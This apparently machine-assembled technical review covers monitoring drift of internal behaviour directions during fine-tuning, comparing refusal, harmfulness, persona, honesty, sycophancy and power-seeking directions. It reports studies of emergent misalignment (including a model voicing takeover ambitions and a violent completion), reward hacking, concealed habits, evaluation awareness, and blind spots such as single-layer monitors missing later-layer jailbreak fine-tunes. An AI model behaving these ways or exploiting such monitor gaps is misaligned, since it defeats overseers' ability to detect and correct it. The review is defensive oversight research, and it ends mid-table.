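# Monitoring the drift of behaviour-relevant directions during training as an oversight tool

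## What is a behaviour direction, and what does it mean for it to drift?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. Developers set these weights in an initial training and then often change them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to teach the model a task, a style or a policy. Monitoring behaviour-relevant directions is a proposed way to oversee fine-tuning. The developer measures the model's internal state at intervals, along a few directions associated with traits such as honesty or harmlessness, and investigates when the measurements change.

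Monitoring drift is useful because updating a model's weights for one task can alter its behaviour on tasks far removed from it, and weight updates are routine. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that providers update models without renaming them, that businesses fine-tune them for work such as medical triage, and that training pipelines increasingly use a model's own filtered outputs to update its weights.

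At each step of fine-tuning, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicted the desired outputs) and adjusts the weights to lower it. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one of these steps. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Much of the research on drift instead uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *LoRA* (2021) introduced and which needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices that are added to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the inner dimension (the rank) is 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W.

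### A change that the training loss does not show

The standard example of an unwanted side effect is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues named it in 2025. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and ambitions to take over the world when answering questions unrelated to code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun".

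Emergent misalignment varies with the test question, the model and the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across test questions. Using insecure code as training data, Schreiber and Goldstein could produce it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used bad medical and financial advice instead and induced it in much smaller models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

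Training loss is a poor guide to these changes, because it measures how well the model reproduces its training examples and falls whether those examples are sound or harmful. Misalignment can also appear after the model has learned most of the task. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, Schreiber and Goldstein found no drop in alignment up to step 8 of 40, by which time the model had learned 93% of the coding task. Alignment fell only later, when a developer tracking progress on the task would have seen little further change. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a predictor of misalignment to training loss alone. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. The predictor missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 16% of the safe ones.

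Loss and broad alignment are somewhat related. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules on one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower loss. But this result covers only a single harmful dataset, and a developer who already knew the dataset was harmful would have little need for a monitor.

### From activations to a direction

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each activation has 4,096 coordinates. A behaviour direction is a unit vector in this space along which activations differ depending on whether a behaviour is present. Experiments have found that many behaviours roughly have such a direction, but there is no guarantee that a given behaviour does.

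The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. Nghiem and colleagues' procedure for harmlessness is typical. They wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's question) describing a safe assistant and five describing an assistant with no safety constraints, and paired each with the same 30 questions, which gives 150 prompts on each side. For every prompt they recorded the activation at the last input token, at one chosen layer. Writing μ₊ and μ₋ for the averages of the two sets, the direction is

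d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

where the double bars denote a vector's length. Since the questions are identical on both sides, most of what the model computes about leadership or cryptocurrency cancels in the subtraction, and the effect of the instruction remains. The labels come from the prompts, though, and not from anything the model went on to do. That detail matters later.

A linear probe comes from the same two sets of activations by another route. It is a classifier that computes a weighted sum w·x + b of the coordinates of an activation x and predicts "present" when the sum is above zero. Training chooses the weight vector w and the offset b to separate the two sets well, most often by logistic regression. The difference of means depends only on the averages, whereas the probe also depends on how the activations spread around them. *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014)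 gives the exact relation for a textbook case. If both classes follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, the ideal weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the class means differ only in the first. The difference of means points along (1, 0). The probe points along (1, −0.6), 31 degrees away, because subtracting some of the second coordinate removes noise from the first. Marks and Tegmark discuss this tilt in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements. They found that difference-of-means directions classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression and were more strongly implicated in causing the model's outputs.

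A drift measurement should use the same method before and after training. Comparing a difference of means from before training with a probe from after it would show a 31-degree "rotation" even if the model had not changed. A refit probe (one trained again on the new model) can also rotate because the covariance Σ changed, even if the class means stayed the same. A frozen probe, which the developer does not retrain, keeps its direction but can lose accuracy.

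### Three quantities that go by the name of drift

Researchers use "drift" for at least three different things. Let h̄₀ be the model's average activation on a fixed set of neutral prompts before fine-tuning, and h̄ₖ the same average at checkpoint k. Let d₀ be the direction extracted before fine-tuning, and dₖ the direction extracted by the same method at checkpoint k.

Projection drift is movement of the average activation along the old direction:

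Δsₖ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d₀

It needs only one pass over the neutral prompts at each checkpoint, and no second extraction. Activations are about 80 times longer in some models than in others, so Nghiem and colleagues divide by the length of h̄₀ before comparing models.

Rotation is the angle θₖ between the old direction and the new one:

cos θₖ = d₀ · dₖ

One direction may be too few. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, with refusals on safety grounds closer to one another than to refusals of requests that were beyond the model or too vague. To compare several directions at once, a developer can collect them into a subspace (the plane, or its higher-dimensional analogue, that they span) and compute principal angles. *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (2012) gives the standard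 recipe. Let the columns of D₀ and Dₖ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the old and new subspaces. Then

cos θ₁, …, cos θₘ = the singular values of D₀ᵀDₖ

Singular values are the stretching factors of a matrix, here all between 0 and 1. The result can differ from comparing each direction separately by cosine. If two perpendicular directions both turn by 30 degrees inside the plane they span, each has a cosine of 0.87 with its original position, but the plane is unchanged, so both principal angles are zero.

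The third quantity is the link between direction and behaviour. A convenient measure is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random case with the behaviour above a random case without it:

Aₖ = Pr( d₀·h(x⁺) > d₀·h(x⁻) )

Here x⁺ is a case in which the model at checkpoint k shows the behaviour, x⁻ is one in which it does not, and h(x) is the activation for case x. Ties count as half. An Aₖ of 1 means that the old direction separates the two kinds of case perfectly, and the link between the direction and the behaviour weakens as Aₖ falls towards the chance level of 0.5. The cases can be single prompts or, when the aim is to find which training runs went wrong, whole checkpoints.

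A toy model shows that each of these can happen alone. Its activations have two coordinates. Two prompts from the positive set give (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two from the negative set give (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The model misbehaves whenever the first coordinate is above zero, so it misbehaves on exactly the positive prompts. We measure projection drift on the same four prompts.

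| What fine-tuning changes | Projection drift | Rotation | AUROC of the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0° | 1 |
| Every activation moves by (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0° | 1 |
| The second coordinate rises by 1 on positive prompts and falls by 1 on negative ones | 0 | 45° | 1 |
| Activations stay put, but later layers now trigger misbehaviour when the second coordinate is above zero | 0 | 0° | 0.5 |

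The shift of 0.5 is harmless because no prompt crosses zero. A shift of 1.5 would push the negative prompts past zero too, and the model would misbehave on all four. Whether projection drift is harmful therefore depends on its size relative to a threshold. In the last row, both geometric measures miss the change in behaviour and stay at zero. Re-extracting the direction from the model's actual behaviour, by contrasting the prompts where it misbehaves with the rest, would reveal a 90-degree turn. However, this requires generating and grading answers at every checkpoint, which is the work an internal monitor is meant to avoid.

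### The same separations in real models

In trained networks, each measure can also change without a matching change in the others, though the separation is less clean. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, then applied them unchanged to two later versions of each: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. The difference-of-means direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, while the frozen probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A probe's output depends only on the component of the activations along its weight vector, so a direction can rotate far into perpendicular dimensions with little effect on the probe's performance. In the reasoning models, 38 control directions built from irrelevant labels, such as whether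 a prompt starts with "How", rotated by comparable amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

Frozen probes do not always hold up this well. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested them on four monitoring tasks and found that 43% lost at least 0.05 AUROC after LoRA fine-tuning. Retraining recovered most of the loss, so the model still represented the distinction, but along a different direction from the one the frozen probe was reading. Together, the two studies suggest that an angle alone is weak evidence of whether a monitor still works. Both also grade probes on identifying the type of prompt, so a probe could still recognise dangerous requests perfectly after the model had begun to comply with them. Tsatsos states explicitly that the study does not measure model behaviour.

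Behaviour can also change while the old direction keeps its effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Adding the honesty vector from the original, aligned model to the fine-tuned model's activations lowered the rate to between 21 and 24% and raised its score on an honesty test above the original's. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction, but the experiment shows only that the old direction still affects the model's behaviour. A vector 30 degrees off target still has 87% of its length along the target, so steering could succeed even if the direction had rotated a fair amount.

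Two models with equal projection drift can also differ in how much harm they do. Nghiem and colleagues, whose monitor tracks seven traits, describe two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model that had moved almost equally far along the main axis of drift. One gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Internal change that doesn't make behaviour worse is benign drift, and any monitoring method has to allow for it.

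The clearest case of a weakened link between internal readings and behaviour comes from Kaplan, who fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the readings and the answers changed together. In Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, the readings rose steadily with the harmful share, but the answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice until three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. The internal reading was therefore a false alarm under the model's default setting, but it was correct for a cheaper setting that an operator might well choose. The link evidently depends on how people run the model as well as on the model itself.

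### How much rotation is only noise

Every direction is an estimate from a finite set of prompts, and two estimates from an unchanged model will disagree. The size of the disagreement is easy to derive. Let δ be the true distance between the class means, V the total variance of activations within a class (summed over all coordinates) and n the number of independent prompts per class. Each class average carries an error with expected squared length V/n, so the estimated difference carries one of 2V/n. With two independent sets of prompts the errors are unrelated. They make each estimated vector longer without making the two agree any better. The dot product of the two estimates therefore averages δ², each squared length averages δ² + 2V/n, and

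cosine ≈ δ² / (δ² + 2V/n) = 1 / (1 + 2V/(nδ²))

Suppose V is 50 times δ² and each class has 150 prompts. The cosine is then about 1/(1 + 2 × 50/150) = 0.6, an apparent rotation of 53 degrees even though the model has not changed. Raising the cosine to 0.95 would take about 1,900 prompts per class.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derived the same formula for two halves of one sample and found it accurate to 0.0015 in simulation. The ratio of 50 is an assumed value for a subtle contrast. For the blatant contrast between harmful and harmless requests, Varshney's measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter model imply a ratio of only 0.4 to 1.4, which gives an apparent rotation of 6 to 11 degrees at 150 prompts per class. The ratio will differ between behaviours. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 datasets about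 assistant behaviour and personality and found the positive and negative activations better separated in some than in others. Adding the direction to the model's activations changed its behaviour more reliably when the separation was better.

Much of this error disappears if the developer uses the same prompts before and after training. The new activation for a prompt x is the old activation plus a change D(x). Both estimates then share the sampling noise from the old activations, and the only new noise comes from variation in D(x) across prompts. Suppose this variation is unrelated to the old noise and has a fiftieth of the original variance V. In the example above, the expected cosine then rises from 0.6 to about 0.996, and the apparent rotation shrinks from 53 degrees to 5.

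That remainder can still mislead when the real effect is small. Varshney compared a model with a copy compressed to 4-bit weights, using the same 89 prompts per class, and got a cosine of 0.965 between their refusal directions. To test whether the direction had really rotated, Varshney repeatedly split the prompts in half and measured how well the compressed model's directions from the two halves agreed. The average was 0.980, with a spread of 0.005, so the shortfall was larger than the estimator's noise. A developer could run the same test at any training checkpoint.

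Shared prompts make a measurement repeatable, but not necessarily accurate. In the worked example, both estimates still lie about 39 degrees from the true direction, and they share the same error. Projection drift along such a direction captures only part of any real movement in the behaviour and mixes it with unrelated movement. The wording of the prompts also has to stay fixed. When Nghiem and colleagues had another model paraphrase all their system prompts, the directions extracted from the unchanged models had an average cosine of 0.88 with the originals, or about 28 degrees, and the lowest was 0.65. The scale of the activations also matters, because a few coordinates can be enormous. Tsatsos found that cosines on unscaled activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within one model family, depending on which prompts were in the sample. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in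 the base model gave steadier results.

If we hold the prompts, wording and scaling fixed, we get a few projections and perhaps an angle or two from each checkpoint. Both harmless and harmful training change these measurements. Measurements from successive checkpoints are similar because the model changes only a little between them, and they may become less closely related to behaviour as training continues. Can we use these measurements to raise an alarm soon after a harmful change, and rarely otherwise?

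## Which safety-relevant behaviours have a direction steady enough to follow?

A drift alarm is useful only if the direction behind it keeps its meaning while the weights change. Four tests cover most of what that requires:

- Reproducibility: extracting the direction again from the same model, with different prompts, gives nearly the same vector.
- Transfer: a direction or probe frozen at one checkpoint still separates the relevant cases at later checkpoints.
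- Behavioural link: measured behaviour changes when activations move along the direction, and stays put when they do not.
- Causal effect: adding the direction to the activations, or removing it, changes the behaviour.

Projection drift is useful only if it is reproducible and linked to behaviour. Transfer matters most to a developer who wants to keep using a probe on individual prompts after an update. A causal effect is less essential, because a measurement can be informative without causing the behaviour. But if the model uses a direction, its link to behaviour is more likely to hold in a run that differs from those used for calibration.

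A developer can repeat the causal test at every checkpoint, as *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) does for refusal. If r is the unit direction extracted from a checkpoint, replacing each activation h with h − (h·r)r removes it. Then

causal effect = 1 − (refusal rate with r removed) / (normal refusal rate)

A fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 5% gives a ratio of about 0.95, and no change gives 0. The ratio becomes unreliable once a checkpoint has mostly stopped refusing, because there is little refusal left to remove.

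### Refusal

Refusal is the most studied behaviour on this list. The usual direction, which Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. It is easy to reproduce. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) extracted it from resampled prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The cosine similarities between the resulting directions were above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. Few prompts are enough. When *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* raised the number from 32 to 128 on Gemma, the measured effects of steering changed by at most 0.04.

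The refusal direction also has a strong causal effect. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), removing it at every layer nearly eliminated refusal, while removing a random direction changed nothing. But after a Llama model was fine-tuned on a few harmful examples, steering it along the refusal direction restored only part of the refusal it had lost.

One model may have several directions steady enough to follow. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) identified refusal directions at different stages of training and tested them on the final model. In each of three models, four to six of these directions could individually push compliance with harmless requests below 80%, and seven or eight remained more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The models were trained with the paper's own method, so ordinary fine-tuning may preserve fewer.

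Ordinary fine-tuning rotates the main refusal direction. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models and a Qwen model for ten epochs (passes through the data) on a mixture of logical reasoning and general dialogue, re-extracting the direction along the way. It turned steadily away from its starting position in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. It rotated strongly in the layers near the output in every model, though in Qwen it rotated more in the middle layers. None of the data was meant to be harmful, so a monitor with a threshold on rotation could trip early in a harmless run. Du and colleagues suspect that the drift is one cause of lost safety, and found that penalising movement along the original direction reduced both the drift and the loss of safety.

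If so, models whose refusal directions have rotated further should behave worse. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared public fine-tunes with instruction-tuned models built from the same base models. The cosine between the paired models' refusal directions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 in a family of Llama models with about 1 billion parameters, and from 0.71 to 0.98 in a family of Qwen models with 1.7 billion. Across 12 models from the two families, the rank correlation between this cosine and the overall loss of performance was about −0.23. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.) With only 12 models, the correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

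However, that overall loss is a poor measure of safety because it averages four scores: safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. A model that starts refusing everything gains on the first two and loses on the third. One Qwen model fine-tuned for tool use became 18 points safer and 30 points worse at answering harmless requests, but its overall loss was less than 1 point. The refusal direction could therefore be more closely related to safety than the correlation of −0.23 suggests.

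Where one measures can affect the cosine as much as the fine-tuning does. For several models, Han and Takahashi could shift the cosine by about 0.5 by reading a different layer or averaging over a different number of final tokens. They also measured a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that someone had fine-tuned as a jailbreak, and got a cosine of 1.00 because they read layer 28 and the fine-tuning had changed only layers 48 to 63. A monitor that reads a single layer cannot detect training confined to later layers.

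Within one harmful run, the link to behaviour looks much tighter. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten synthetic harmful examples and represented refusal by a cone, meaning all the sums of a few basis directions with non-negative weights. During training, activations on harmful prompts had a smaller and smaller component in the original cone's subspace. The subspace re-extracted from the fine-tuned model also turned away from the original, measured as 1 minus the average cosine of the principal angles between them. The attack success rate rose at the same time. But any two quantities that change steadily during a run will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Comparing different runs is a harder test, and refusal directions have not clearly passed it.

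### Harmfulness, and why a rotated direction can still work

Judging a request harmful is different from refusing it, so a harmfulness direction can stay accurate in a model that has begun to comply with dangerous requests.

This direction also has the best evidence on transfer. In Tsatsos's comparison of four base models with their successors, frozen probes stayed accurate although the direction had rotated, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. AUROC rose by 0.027 and 0.006 for the two smallest rotations, both 17 degrees, and changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 for the five largest, which were between 30 and 35 degrees.

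Some geometry explains why this is possible. Suppose the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round Gaussian clouds with the same spread, and their centres are d′ spreads apart. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other has

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the probe points at an angle θ to that line, it captures only the component of the separation along its own direction, so

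AUROC = Φ(d′ cos θ/√2)

On the reasoning model made from Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.09. The direction had rotated by 35 degrees, so the frozen probe should keep 82% of that separation, a d′ of 1.71, and score 0.886. It actually scored 0.897, compared with 0.908 on the base model. Even the pessimistic prediction is only about 0.04 below the new probe's score, because AUROC changes slowly when it is already near 0.9.

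A frozen probe's loss compared with its performance on the old model can be even smaller. Suppose the gap between the class centres is (1, 0) before training and (1, 0.7) afterwards. The direction has rotated by 35 degrees, but a frozen probe along the first coordinate still finds a gap of 1. It misses only the extra separation in the second coordinate, which a new probe could use. The measurements fit this picture fairly well. In all eight comparisons, a probe trained on the successor did better on it than the base model's probe had done on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052.

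Frozen probes on the four reasoning models also kept more separation than the angle predicts, 88 to 98% rather than 82 to 86%. That could happen if some of the rotation is towards directions in which both classes are widely scattered. Such rotation changes the angle between the class centres but does little to help any classifier, so a new probe gains little over the old one. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it rests on four models.

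A high AUROC can also come from the wording of the prompts. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). A classifier that only counted short sequences of characters in the text reached an AUROC of 0.728. The base models' probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, so they clearly detected more than vocabulary. On a second set, drawn mostly from a benchmark called OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, with an advantage of only 0.03 for the Llama model. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

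The probes' error rates were less stable than their rankings. On the reasoning models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38 to 68% of the harmless but alarming requests. Similarly, when Nghiem and colleagues paraphrased the prompts behind their seven trait directions, AUROC hardly changed, but at a fixed threshold their monitor missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints, up from 1.8%. A frozen direction may keep ranking cases correctly long after its threshold needs resetting.

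Frozen probes can perform worse after other kinds of update. In Duan's tests, described earlier, many probes lost accuracy after LoRA fine-tuning. The evidence on transfer is encouraging for harmfulness, but a developer has to check transfer for each kind of update.

### When the directions form

A fixed direction makes more sense as a reference if it formed before the training the developer wants to monitor. The best evidence on timing comes from Olmo 3 7B, an open model with many published checkpoints. In an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions across 39 of these checkpoints, from random initial weights to the finished chat model. They extracted one direction for each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence or privacy violation, using 1,000 harmful prompts per kind and a fixed set of harmless ones.

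The probes separated harmful and benign prompts very well even near the random starting weights, before the model could have learned anything about harm, because some words appeared in only one set. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in other vocabulary, AUROC at early checkpoints fell from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. The starting model scored near chance only when the benign prompts kept the structure of the harmful ones, and on those prompts the score rose gradually over training. A developer who tests a direction on easy prompts could therefore mistake a steady difference in vocabulary for a steady direction.

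The directions stayed similar within each of three phases (early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training) but were much less similar between phases. The largest shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses worked examples to teach a model to answer like an assistant. Later post-training largely preserved the new directions. The seven directions never merged into one, and the privacy direction stayed furthest from the rest.

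Large shifts happened at the same checkpoints for every kind of harm and for the harmless prompts. This agrees with Tsatsos's finding that directions built from irrelevant labels rotate about as much as the harmfulness direction. Much of the apparent movement in a safety direction is probably a change in the whole activation space, and distinguishing the two requires tracking some irrelevant directions as well.

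Harmfulness directions became easy to extract long before they became useful for steering. Steering the finished model with directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make it incoherent. Directions from about 100,000 steps into pretraining onwards had modest, predictable effects, and those from post-training had much stronger ones. Steering towards harmfulness raised the refusal rate from about 31% to nearly 100% in some cases, but steering away from it lowered refusal only slightly, so a harmful request is apparently one of several triggers for refusal.

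Refusal itself appears later in training. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), an OLMo base model seldom refused, and removing its candidate refusal direction had a negligible effect. By SFT the model had a working refusal direction, and from then on that direction stayed closely aligned with the final one. For a developer fine-tuning a finished chat model, that model is the natural reference point, because a direction from the base model would predate the largest shift.

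### Misaligned personas

Emergent misalignment resembles a change of character, so researchers have looked for directions that represent character traits. A persona vector is a behaviour direction for a trait, such as being evil. Researchers extract it by contrasting responses that express the trait with responses that don't.

The causal evidence is strong but narrow. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews earlier work in which removing one difference-of-means direction from every layer cut a model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction only from the update added by fine-tuning lowered the rate to just 13%. Most of the movement along the direction must therefore arise indirectly, as later layers process the update's output, which favours monitoring activations over inspecting weight changes. Fine-tunes on different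 datasets converged on similar directions, but they all began from the same released model, so the agreement may not extend to others.

These directions seem to form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from successive pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, and even the early ones successfully steered the finished chat model. The paper concludes that "the same direction persists across all alignment stages", but its map of the vectors shows them changing through most of pretraining and settling only near the end. As with the honesty vector in the previous section, successful steering requires the old and new directions to overlap substantially, but they can still be far from identical.

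Nghiem and colleagues compared drift along an "evil" persona vector with the measured rate of misaligned answers. Once calibrated for each model, the drift measure ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.939. The comparison covers many runs and several datasets, so it is better evidence of a link to behaviour than a trend within one run.

### Honesty and belief

"Honesty" covers at least two things that a probe might detect: whether a statement is true, and whether the model is trying to deceive. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five types of truth. A probe trained on any one type worked on the other four, but did poorly when the model lied to please the user and when the truth contradicted what the user expected. A probe trained on all these cases together did well on every one. An honesty direction will therefore probably miss sycophantic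 lies unless the developer includes them in the training examples.

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on transfer. The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents meant to instil hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. As a side effect, the models became less able to tell real things from invented ones. Qwen3-14B gave Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real before this training and a 53% chance after it. The researchers took truth probes fitted to the original model on unrelated facts and applied them unchanged to statements that various real and invented things exist.

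On the original Qwen model, the probes separated real things from fiction with an AUROC of 0.84. This fell to 0.65 after the document training, then rose to 0.75 after a further stage taught the model to conceal its habit. A gentler method, which trains the update on the base model and adds it to the chat model, gave 0.75 and 0.83 at the same two stages. The probes were more stable on Llama-3.3-70B, where the AUROC started at 0.84 and then stayed between 0.80 and 0.83.

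But a fall in this AUROC need not mean that the probe has failed. If a model comes to treat Tyrell Corporation as real, an accurate probe of its beliefs ought to score the statement as true, which counts as an error when the labels reflect the real world. The models' own answers suggest that some of this happened. In the original Qwen model, the average probability given to things being real was 87 points higher for real things than for made-up ones. The gap shrank to 70 points with the gentler method and 31 with direct training. The probes' gap shrank in the same order, from 30 points to 19 and 10. However, the gap in the answers shrank because made-up things gained credibility, while the probes' gap shrank mainly because real things lost it. The belief direction therefore tracks the model's overall confusion, but doesn't show whether the confusion is about real or made-up things.

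The causal evidence for honesty comes from the steering experiment in the previous section, where steering a fine-tuned Llama model with the original model's honesty vector roughly halved its rate of misaligned answers.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can have a highly reproducible direction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) extracted a sycophancy direction at each of six checkpoints from 450 multiple-choice items, each with one answer that agrees with the user and one that does not. It then extracted a second direction from 300 items in a different style. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.89 to 0.96 at every checkpoint. The direction is therefore well defined throughout training, but these figures don't measure how far it turns between checkpoints.

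Attempts to steer sycophancy have given contradictory results. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found steering strengths that raised or lowered the sycophancy rate while keeping the share of answers that fitted neither category at 10% or less. By contrast, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for a direction behind one form of sycophancy, in which the model gives way when a user pushes back, and found no usable one in either model it tested. The same paper describes earlier work that may explain the conflict. One group could detect sycophancy easily throughout a model but could steer it only through a few attention heads in the middle layers. Another separated sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise, and both from honest agreement. Anyone building a monitor for sycophancy would therefore have to specify which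 kind it tracks, and a direction that detects that kind might not be one that affects the model's behaviour.

### Power-seeking, corrigibility and overlapping traits

Most of the evidence on power-seeking and on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and oversight) comes from Nghiem and colleagues' work on seven trait directions. The other five are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, sycophancy and confidence.

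Power-seeking is the hardest of the seven directions to reproduce. When the researchers rebuilt every direction from random subsets of the system prompts, the cosine with the original averaged 0.94, but the lowest was 0.68, for power-seeking in Llama. Power-seeking also had the lowest cosine in the paraphrasing test described earlier, 0.65 in Qwen. One difficulty is that the direction partly measures corrigibility, because one of the prompts on its negative side describes a model that is "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight".

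The directions for different traits overlap. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility tend to point the same way, and roughly opposite to sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The average absolute cosine between two trait directions ranges from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.42 in Gemma, and the largest for any pair is 0.66. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a shift of 1 along one also registers as a shift of 0.5 along the other. The corrigibility reading can therefore change because the model has become less harmless, even if its corrigibility hasn't changed.

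Overlap between the directions also makes drift look simpler than it is. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in the seven readings across calibration runs. Nghiem and colleagues tested how much of this the overlap alone could produce by replacing the real drift with random drift of the same size and projecting it onto the same directions. In 95% of trials, the leading axis accounted for no more than 54.5% of the variance. So fine-tuning does push models in a shared direction, but the overlap could explain much of the axis's apparent dominance.

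The traits that matter also differ between models. The researchers removed each trait in turn and ranked the seven by how much the monitor's calibration AUROC fell. They compared the rankings for Llama, Mistral and Qwen, leaving out Gemma because its AUROC stayed near the maximum whichever trait was removed. The median rank correlation between two models was 0.04, which is practically no agreement. Honesty ranked first in Mistral and sixth in the other two. Power-seeking and sycophancy ranked in the bottom three in all three models, power-seeking partly because its reading moved little in most runs. The choice of traits still matters. A monitor using only harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint, while one using honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility did as well as one using all seven.

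These rankings measure how well a trait predicts emergent misalignment. They don't show whether a shift along "corrigibility" means that the model will resist correction. The steering evidence is no more specific. Judges compared steered and unsteered answers on a scale where 0.5 is a tie. The average over the seven traits ranged from 0.69 in Llama to 0.52 in Mistral, where the confidence interval included 0.5. It is safest to use the seven directions together, as a joint measurement, and Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating them as separate probes for seven behaviours.

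### Reward hacking and awareness of being tested

A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by special-casing the tests its code has to pass. Tsatsos describes a 2026 study by Leon Bergen and colleagues, who trained difference-of-means probes on synthetic examples of reward hacking and found that the probes worked in evaluation environments absent from the training data. The study kept the model fixed, so it did not test whether a probe keeps working on similar tasks as the model changes, which a training monitor needs.

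Awareness of being tested also matters for all the other behaviours, because researchers use measured behaviour to check whether a direction is linked to what the model does. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which could make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Nghiem and colleagues chose to monitor activations partly to reduce this problem, but they say their results offer no guarantee for evaluation-aware behaviour.

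### How the behaviours compare

The table shows each behaviour's grade on the four tests. "Not assessed" means none of the studies described above ran the test for that behaviour, though other studies may have.

| Behaviour | Reproducibility | Transfer | Behavioural link | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Good | Partial: stable after SFT in OLMo, but rotates widely in public fine-tunes | Mixed: close within one harmful run, weak across 12 models | Strong |
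| Harmfulness of requests | Good for blatant cases; varies with the kind of harm | Good for ranking, poor for fixed thresholds | Not assessed | Partial: raises refusal far more than it lowers it |
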